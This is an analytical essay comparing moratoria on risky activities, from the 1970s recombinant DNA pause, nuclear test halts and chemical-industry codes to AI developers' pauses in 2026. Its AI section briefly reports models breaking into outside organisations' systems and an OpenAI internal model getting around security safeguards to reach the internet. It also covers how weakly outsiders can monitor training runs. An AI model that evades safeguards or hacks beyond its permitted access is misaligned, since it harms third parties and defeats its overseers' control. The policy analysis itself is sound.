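The scientists also had new evidence. Specialists who met that June in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that gene splicing could not make the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause an epidemic. In September Stanley Cohen circulated the results of an experiment in which living bacteria had joined DNA from different species by themselves, which suggested that the kind of recombination the guidelines restricted might already occur in nature. Critics replied that the bacteria had done so under artificial conditions, and that the Falmouth conclusion covered only one strain.

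Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that month, citing the new findings. In the House, the chairman of the full committee held up Rogers's bill, and a revised version in 1978 never reached a floor vote. It's hard to say how much of this was due to evidence and how much to lobbying, because the lobbyists were often the people who had produced the evidence. Supporters of regulation also disagreed about who should enforce it and whether cities could set stricter rules, so the bills might have stalled anyway.

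The threat did not always restrain individual laboratories. The premature use of a plasmid at UCSF happened in early 1977, when a federal law looked likely. A scandal could have brought harsher rules on every biologist in the country, but the time saved would help only the laboratory that took the risk. This is the free-rider problem in the ten-company example. When the breach became public at the end of September, Congress was already losing interest, and the news did not revive the threat.

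### Whether the NIH rules outlasted the threat

There is little sign that compliance with the NIH guidelines weakened after 1978, as it should have if fear of Congress had been the main reason for obeying them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in two patients abroad without the necessary approval. He had to give up a senior post and lost some of his federal funding. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee rejected a proposal to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code. Companies with no federal grants also began sending some of their projects to the NIH for review.

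The NIH could still withdraw funding, which explains the universities' compliance well. Companies probably wanted to reassure neighbours and investors, and some operated in towns with their own ordinances. The guidelines also became much easier to follow, because the NIH relaxed them repeatedly from 1978 onwards as scientists gained experience. As a result, nobody found out whether laboratories would have kept to the strict 1976 rules once Congress had lost interest.

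### Evidence from toxic emissions

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) tested whether companies restrain themselves more when regulation is more likely. It covered 17 toxic chemicals across the American states from 1987 to 1992. No regulation required cuts in these chemicals, but total emissions fell by 40%.

Nobody can observe the probability of a future law, so the study used the share of each state's population that belonged to two large conservation groups as a proxy. Pollution might affect membership, so the study first predicted membership from characteristics such as education and voting, then compared the prediction with emissions. States with higher predicted membership released significantly less of the chemicals per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries.

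The result fits the theory but doesn't separate the threat of a law from other causes. A state with more graduates may have newer factories, and its conservation groups can embarrass a company without lobbying for a law. Companies also had to start publishing their emissions in this period. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were first published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Those cuts could equally reflect pressure from investors.

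In 1991 the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 chemicals. It offered good publicity and some technical help, and set no penalties. Emissions of those chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Companies may have cut the 17 further because they expected the agency to regulate them next, although the agency may also have picked chemicals that were easier to cut.

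### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own code, shows what can happen when a voluntary programme has no penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association created the code in 1989 and required all its members, about 180 companies, to join.

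King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a code with more than 100 management practices but no required level of performance. For example, the code called for continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how large they should be. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of sanctions, and it may also have been part of the reason the distillers didn't punish Seagram.

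King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. In one of their statistical models, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. Another, which compared each company with itself over time, showed no clear effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that few plants in those data changed membership status, so the second model could easily have missed an effect.

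Their own study followed 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants did no better than comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7–9% higher, roughly equal to losing a year of the industry's average progress. These results correct for the possibility that companies that were going to clean up anyway might have been more likely to join. The correction used circumstances at a company's other plants, such as strict local pollution rules, that made joining cheaper without directly changing pollution at the plant in question. Without the correction, the programme would have looked effective, because between 1990 and 2000 air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% a year at others.

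The correction assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. That may not always be true, though the study's statistical checks supported it. The finding also covers only the programme's early form. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when critics raised the poor results, the industry answered that it had replaced the old codes and added outside verification of security measures.

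Nuclear power companies had a similar association, but theirs could report members to a federal regulator. King and Lenox report that the association twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care ran no comparable risk. If Congress had eventually passed a stricter law, it would have applied to careful and careless companies alike.

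### Restraint that prevents a stronger law

Environmental campaigners have long complained that companies use voluntary measures to stop governments from doing more. Maxwell and colleagues mention that Union Carbide reportedly cited Responsible Care as a reason for refusing stricter environmental commitments. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite researchers who used the trade association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, the programme may have reduced the chance of a law without reducing pollution.

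Maxwell and colleagues defend voluntary measures that head off a law. In their model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, but winning it would take time and money worth 40. The public would gain 60 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign by offering restraint worth about 60. People get less protection than the law would have given them, but they are no worse off because they save the time and money a campaign would have taken. In the full model, the public does somewhat better, because companies' early restraint improves what people could win by campaigning anyway, so companies have to offer more to prevent a campaign.

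This defence assumes that neither side's lobbying changes the effectiveness of the other's too much, and that the public can see what companies have done. That was hard under Responsible Care because outsiders could not easily tell good members from bad ones. The model also assumes that voluntary measures are binding, like cleaner equipment built into a factory, but a moratorium is much easier to reverse. A company could halt work while a bill was before Congress and resume after the campaign for it had broken up, leaving the public to pay the 40 again. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, likewise concluded that agreements with polluters could leave society worse off.

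The defence is therefore stronger for a halt that leads to enforceable rules, as the one in Cambridge did, than for one that only outlasts public interest. Lawmakers could also keep a bill ready throughout a moratorium, so that a company thinking of resuming would still face a serious threat of legislation.

A moratorium needs a continuing threat of legislation because it costs the company money every year. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it after the threat has gone, since most of the money is already spent. But a company will keep to a moratorium only while the expected yearly cost of a law is higher than the yearly cost of the moratorium. A new government, a court ruling or a competing news story could therefore end the moratorium without anyone deciding that the activity had become safe.

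When lawmakers favour the activity, there may never be a threat of legislation. Lyon (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has ruled out a tax. Such a government can still offer praise and technical help. But with r close to zero, companies that have no other reason to hold back will agree only to restraint that costs them almost nothing.

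## Which conditions separate the moratoria that held from those that failed

The threat of a law, like most conditions that might sustain a moratorium, has a mixed record. It helped get two universities in Cambridge to observe a moratorium in 1976, but it did not keep American distillers to theirs twenty years later. In the table, "capable actors" are those who could have carried out the halted activity at the time.

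| Case | Length | Capable actors | Value forgone | Substitute | Verification | Outsiders | Gatekeeper or law | Exit condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 7 months | Few groups at first | Discoveries and credit | Other gene splicing | None | None known | Research funder | Better safety knowledge, with a meeting planned | Binding rules |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | 7 months | Two universities | Riskier experiments | Lower-risk research | None known | Laboratories elsewhere | City council | Review board's report | Binding rules |
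| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | 1 year | A handful of groups | Discoveries and credit | Other flu research | None | None known | Research funders | 60 days, then national safety rules | Members lifted it where governments were ready |
| Virus funding pause, 2014–17 | 3 years | 21 funded projects | Discoveries and credit | Safer studies | Grant review | Laboratories with other money | US funders | New federal policy | Binding funding rules |
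| Heritable editing, since 2015 | 11 years | Clinics with a few specialists | Little until it is safer | Embryo selection | None | He Jiankui, later start-ups | Law or policy in many countries | Safety and social consensus | Outsider bypassed it |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | 2 years | None yet | Almost nothing yet | Mirror molecules | None | None known | Some funders | Compelling evidence of safety | In force, untested |
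| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Under 3 years | Three members, then France | New weapons | Weak | Partial | France | None | One-year term, then none | Member abandoned it |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | 18 months | At least five states | New weapons | Weak | Foreign seismometers from 1986 | United States and others | None | Term extended several times | Member abandoned it |
| Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | About 30 years | Eight states that have tested | New weapon designs | Simulation | Good above 500 tonnes | India, Pakistan, North Korea | Treaty not in force | Treaty taking effect | In force, breaches alleged |
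| Liquor advertising, 1936–96 | 60 years on radio, 48 on television | Distillers | Little at first, more later | Other advertising | Complete | Brewers and winemakers | Broadcasters | None | Members abandoned it |
| Amazon soy, 2006–26 | Almost 20 years | About 30 traders | Little for traders, more for landowners | Land already cleared | Satellites and auditors | Buyers of about 10% of the crop | Customers for it, state tax law against it | Members satisfied with forest protection | Most members left |

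A moratorium counts as having held if its members refrained until it ended on its own terms or binding rules replaced it, or if they still refrain from something they could do. The four laboratory pauses held by that standard, and the current nuclear test moratoria have too, unless the American accusations prove right. The two earlier nuclear halts, the norm against heritable editing, the liquor ban and the soy pact failed, although the liquor ban and the soy pact lasted for decades first. Mirror bacteria belong in neither group, because nobody can make them.

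### Testing the conditions

If a condition were enough by itself, no moratorium that had it would fail. If it were necessary, none would hold without it.

Good verification is neither necessary nor sufficient for a moratorium to hold. The scientists' pauses on recombinant DNA and flu research held without inspectors, as far as anyone knows. The soy moratorium collapsed even though satellites and auditors monitored the farms. The distillers' agreement not to run commercials also collapsed, even though anyone could see a violation, because the distillers no longer wanted the agreement.

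The 1958 halt failed with only three members, while about 30 soy traders kept their pact for almost twenty years. The hazard model of cartels also showed no clear effect from the number of members.

Moratoria backed by a gatekeeper have a better record, but the distillers abandoned their agreement not to advertise on air even though broadcasters refused to sell them airtime. The nuclear powers have refrained from testing for about thirty years, although they need no one's permission to test.

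Every failed moratorium had outsiders, though they did not always cause the failure. The soy pact broke up when outsiders bought only about a tenth of the crop, and the American test halt survived seven Chinese tests between 1993 and 1996. What the outsiders could do mattered more. French tests could help one side in the Cold War, brewers could sell to the distillers' customers, and He Jiankui could act with only one clinic.

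A clear exit condition seems to help most when someone is already working on what will replace the moratorium. Scientists, Cambridge residents and federal advisers were drafting or debating new rules during their pauses. But the 1958 halt failed even though diplomats were negotiating a treaty throughout it. A deadline can also become a formality. Herzog and Parson describe a five-year World Trade Organization moratorium on one kind of intellectual property complaint, which members kept extending without substantive discussion.

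A substitute for the halted activity comes closer to being necessary. Every moratorium that held had a reasonable one, and the two nuclear halts that collapsed within three years had only weak ones. The soy pact and the liquor ban show that a substitute isn't enough. Part of this pattern may be hindsight, though, because one can find some alternative to almost any activity afterwards.

A moratorium can hold even when its members give up a good deal, as the nuclear powers have by forgoing tests that would help them design new weapons. But each member has to lose less by refraining than it would by leaving. No case in the table is an exception, partly because the condition is nearly circular. Often the only sign that a member expected to gain by leaving is that it left. The condition is useful when someone can estimate the losses in advance, as auditors did with the soy traders' tax benefits.

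### What other comparisons concluded

Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria to draw lessons for climate engineering. They chose moratoria that had taken effect since about 1950, covered a well-defined activity, caused significant debate, and had an adequate literature. At least some supporters of each one also had to see it as temporary or conditional. Seven, including the moratorium on commercial whaling, came from diplomacy, and five came from biomedicine. None of the twelve was an agreement among competing companies to give up a product they were already selling.

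Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium buys time to study a poorly understood danger and design controls. A bargaining moratorium stops provocative acts, such as nuclear tests, that could wreck a negotiation. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong whatever its risks. Better safety data can end the first kind and a deal can end the second, but neither will satisfy a moral objection. Herzog and Parson left out heritable genome editing, which in 2016 they counted as only a proposed moratorium. Their distinction still explains much of the trouble over the conditions for ending that moratorium, because the 2015 summit asked for both safety and social consensus, and laboratory progress can help only with safety.

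They also judged the recombinant DNA pause highly effective and the flu pause less so, although scientists apparently kept to both. Scientists can therefore keep to a moratorium without achieving its purpose.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but its discussion of moratoria is based on genetic engineering alone. Vermeer thinks the recombinant DNA pause held because a small community agreed about the risks and kept to technical questions. Heritable editing involved more people, more commercial interest and ethical disputes that were harder to settle. He concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks.

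As the table shows, consensus about the danger was neither necessary nor sufficient for a moratorium to hold. In 2018 scientists widely agreed that it was too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and He Jiankui did it anyway. In 2012 flu researchers disagreed sharply with their critics about the danger, yet they kept their pause for a year. Some biologists who doubted the danger in 1974 also refrained from the experiments. Consensus probably makes a halt easier to arrange, but people also refrain because funders or legislators are worried.

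Vermeer also found that governments control physical things more easily than knowledge. American export rules probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users still got it. The cases in the table are a poor test of this idea, because almost all of them involved something physical, such as a virus, an embryo, a bomb or a crop.

### Antarctic minerals and human cloning

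Two further cases test these patterns. In 1976 the states that jointly manage Antarctica agreed to hold off mining while they negotiated rules for it. Companies were reluctant to invest there without legal rights, so the states gave up little by waiting. In 1988 the states unanimously adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Environmental groups campaigned against it, and in 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify it, which was enough to stop it taking effect. In 1991 the states adopted a protocol that banned mining instead.

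Herzog and Parson call this mining ban a fifty-year moratorium because members can hold a conference to review it after that time. The United States also insisted on a right to withdraw. If a change to the mining rules fails to take effect within three years, a state may withdraw and start mining two years later.

The Antarctic halt had the features that helped other moratoria, including that its members gave up little and negotiators were working on permanent rules. Its members expected it to end in regulated mining, but it lasted long enough for two of them to change their minds. Anyone who joins a halt expecting to resume later risks other members changing their minds in the meantime.

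Human reproductive cloning became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers not to attempt it. The biotechnology industry's association agreed at once, and several scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria. In 1998 drug companies and research groups lobbied successfully against a broad criminal ban, citing these promises and the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over cloning.

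A few people outside mainstream science said they would clone a child anyway, but there is still no verified case. Greely, writing for Stanford Law School in 2015, saw no good reason to believe that any of them had succeeded. One said he had implanted cloned embryos, but that none led to a successful birth. Clonaid, a project linked to a religious sect, claimed 13 living clones but never let anyone test them.

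Countries failed to agree on a binding convention against human cloning, so strong international law does not explain the lack of cloned births. Scientists condemned both cloning and heritable editing, and in both cases someone was willing to go ahead, but apparently only He Jiankui, who edited embryos, succeeded. His tool already worked in human embryos, so technical difficulty probably explains more of the difference than the strength of the condemnation.

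### Conditions that occur together

The pauses on recombinant DNA and flu research both took place in small, publicly funded fields with no product close to sale. The soy pact differed in all three respects, so comparing it with those pauses can't show which one mattered. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only eleven rows.

Comparisons within one case are more informative because fewer conditions change at once. The laboratories racing to clone the insulin gene in 1977 had the same main funder as the scientists in the 1974 moratorium and stricter rules, but competition was fiercer, and one laboratory broke the rules. The soy traders' monitoring and membership had barely changed when Mato Grosso's tax law took effect in January 2026, yet most of the traders left. The nuclear cases are harder to interpret because simulation, monitoring and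 relations between the rivals all improved between 1961 and the 1990s.

A moratorium that members are free to leave seems to need two conditions to hold. Each important member must expect to lose more by leaving than by staying, and outsiders must be unable to defeat the moratorium's purpose or take much of what the members give up. A workable substitute for the halted activity may be a third condition. Verification, a gatekeeper, a small membership, agreement about the danger and a definite exit condition all help in some settings, but for each of these, at least one moratorium held, or at least lasted for decades, without it.

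### Missing cases and hidden breaches

Even these conclusions rest on a small and unusual set of cases. Researchers can study only recorded moratoria, and Herzog and Parson excluded proposed moratoria that failed before taking effect. Greely thought in 2015 that a couple of examples were too few to judge the Asilomar approach at all. The cases also aren't fully independent, since the flu researchers partly copied the recombinant DNA pause.

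Secret breaches also make the record look better than it was. If two laboratories break a pause and each breach has a 20% chance of coming to light, there is a 64% chance that neither does. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, and Vermeer notes that they joined its consensus. Their government had signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, but it was secretly developing them at the time of the meeting and continued for years afterwards. If a Soviet weapons laboratory had carried out one of the deferred experiments during the pause, scientists abroad would probably not have known.

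Some collections contain only successes. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many had thought them inevitable. Maas, who wrote it, has listed about 160 candidates but says many need much more study. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three areas where people were cautious despite strong incentives, including trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such collections can show which features successful cases of restraint share, but not whether the failures had the same features.

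They can, however, exclude cases where the parties gave up nothing. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. Few cases in the table would qualify. The soy traders feared a boycott, the distillers feared action by Congress, the nuclear powers feared one another's tests, and mirror bacteria cannot yet be made. The recombinant DNA pause, which lasted seven months, and the flu research pause, which lasted a year, come closest, although those scientists also had to consider their own safety and their funders.

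## How far these conditions hold for commercial AI

The best-known proposal for a moratorium on AI never took effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technology, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk signed but launched his own AI company that July. In the 1974 Berg letter, biologists promised to stop their own experiments, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter had no large training runs to stop.

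### Pledges and pauses before November 2026

Some frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, promised restraint in their own safety rules and later made those promises depend on what rivals did. In 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

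In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold, which ended on 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that August to a race under a caution flag, the same comparison Cook-Deegan had made for the biologists of the 1970s. But he noted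 that racing drivers must obey the flag, whereas the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic could take only the first of these steps alone. That step lets outsiders observe a company's work but does not slow it down.

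Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that one of OpenAI's internal models had got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. AP reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commits the companies to slow down, and they face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord. It resembles Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of good practice, more than it resembles a moratorium.

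### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, would move "from November to January", a delay of at least six weeks, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he promised a longer delay if progress by January was not good enough.

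Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that protect the weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement.

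Anthropic continued much of its other work. It kept selling its existing models and released two updated ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and a delay in pretraining doesn't by itself stop a company from improving older models with further training.

Anthropic's delay counts as a unilateral moratorium because the company has publicly announced both the delay and the improvements it wants before resuming. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's 1985 halt to nuclear tests, which no other nuclear power matched. One difference is that Amodei directed his main request to Congress rather than to his competitors.

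It's hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of a year at that speed as in 92 weeks at the old speed.

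Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It adds that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before it listed its shares. That disclosure makes the delay less surprising but more believable, because a company can be sued over a false statement in a prospectus. The commentary also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and probably lost a large part of its lead as a result. If so, the earlier hold may have weakened Anthropic's position more than the new one.

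Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise can't show what investors thought of the delay, because a major index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that evening, which forced some funds to buy them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety campaigners who had once been close allies.

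### OpenAI and Google at the end of November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's statement. It proposes limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. Altman and Brockman announced no new halt. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted.

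Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, twelve days before the two statements. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, and Google claimed it ranked first on an index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some people online contrasted the release with Anthropic's delay. But Google had not announced a halt, so it broke no promise, and nobody has shown that either company was responding to the other. The release date is also weak evidence of whether Google has slowed its training since, because a company trains a model before releasing it. Still, while Anthropic holds back new models, its customers can compare its old ones with Google's latest.

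### A few developers with a lot to lose

A joint halt in the United States would need few members. Berkowitz counts four leading laboratories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and the others will struggle to catch up. Even with Meta, which also builds advanced models, the group would be closer in size to the three members of the 1958 nuclear test halt than to the 30 or so traders in the soy pact.

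AI companies have far more money at stake than the laboratories that paused gene splicing or flu research. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The company's share offering in November raised $81 billion, the largest on record, and by the end of the month its market value was about $1.3 trillion. That is roughly twenty times the annual revenue reported in August, so investors are mostly paying for income they expect later, much of it presumably from models that don't yet exist. A long halt would threaten that future income more than current sales.

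The companies' leads over one another are also short. According to 80,000 Hours, each week that one company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers, so none wants to go first, even if slowing down would make them all safer. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September promises had already worried some start-ups that depend on the two companies' models.

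It isn't clear whether the companies are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it knew the others would, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by going ahead anyway. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards fits an assurance game. Its 2025 rule and Anthropic's February 2026 change also fit, because both concern what happens when a rival does not hold back. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to describe itself the same way. So far companies have held back for weeks or a few months, and a company would gain more by resuming alone during a longer halt.

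### Chinese developers and the limit on delay

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the September essay, he wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

If American companies lead by L months of progress and slow to a fraction s of their present speed while Chinese developers maintain theirs, the lead shrinks by 1 − s months each month and disappears after L/(1 − s) months. A nine-month lead would last nine months under a complete halt and eighteen months at half speed. In both cases, American progress is delayed by nine months in total, because the companies can't delay by more than their lead without falling behind, however they spread the delay out.

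This is a problem for Amodei's own proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of six to twelve months allows one extra year at most. He therefore also wants to lengthen the lead, by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by making it harder to steal or copy American models. The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, because slower American progress would then slow them too. It may be about right if they can get enough chips and catch up independently.

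Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or modify the model, and no later agreement can undo the release. A joint halt in the United States could therefore delay dangerous capabilities, but once a developer outside the agreement had published a model with those capabilities, the halt could not keep them from people who want to misuse them.

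China has shown little interest in joining. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and a monopoly over regulation. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei himself considered a global pause unlikely. Restricting China's access to chips while asking it to cooperate may also make agreement harder, although the restrictions could give China a reason to negotiate.

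### What outsiders can see of a training run

AI training has no detection network like the one for nuclear tests. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a company can use the same one to train a new model and to run existing models for customers. Permitted and forbidden work could therefore look much the same from outside, as it does at the old nuclear test sites.

The companies can be slow to disclose their own incidents. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking ability, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. The premature use of a plasmid at UCSF in 1977 similarly took more than six months to become public.

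Embedded evaluators could do much better. Amodei proposed giving them desks, company computers and access to staff, and letting them publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Such access can produce work like METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, which drew on internal data and interviews that no outsider would otherwise have had. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily produce a formal risk report that satisfied the rules but revealed little.

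OpenAI has instead offered perplexity as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI has begun publishing it for its models and proposes using it with other tests to set thresholds. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based mainly on perplexity. Diario TI also reports that outsiders can't check the figures, because they come from OpenAI's own code.

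### Who could withhold something the developers need

Frontier developers need chips, data centres and enormous amounts of money, so the companies that supply these could be powerful gatekeepers. But most of them earn more when development continues. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, sells the chips. Amazon and Microsoft own large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Siegler. This gives them less reason to care which one wins, and they might accept a joint slowdown that also reduced spending. But neither is known to have made its support conditional on a slowdown.

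Researchers have some influence because every company wants them. According to thezvi's quotations from the November essay, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may spread safety measures that require little time or money. A practice that put a company months behind would be harder to spread, because many researchers also want to work on the best models.

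The strongest potential gatekeeper is the US government. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, which would let officials delay them. Yet according to Alberto, Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A president with that view can veto a law, which reduces the threat of legislation that usually makes companies take voluntary restraint seriously.

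AI companies face some threat of regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on other people's terms. Lotz wrote at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Many of the scientists who accepted regulation in 1977 instead wanted a national law that would limit what states and cities could do.

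### Permitted work and conditions for restarting

Developers can sell and improve their existing models as a valuable substitute for training more powerful ones. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building stronger systems tomorrow, people could still use today's systems, and have barely explored what these could do in science, medicine and business. Anthropic's existing models bring in revenue during the delay, so the company can afford to wait more easily than a firm with nothing to sell.

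But some of the permitted work also helps advance the halted work. Better tools for programmers help AI companies write their own software, and Anthropic uses Claude for more than 80% of the code it adds to its systems. The line between safety research and capability research is just as uncertain. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, would probably make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify for the exemption from its 14-day rule.

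The exit conditions have mostly been the companies' own judgements. In August OpenAI ended the hold on its largest training run when it was ready to proceed. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether its model Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment are good enough. Amodei's proposed law would be stricter, because it would let an agency extend the waiting period and block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

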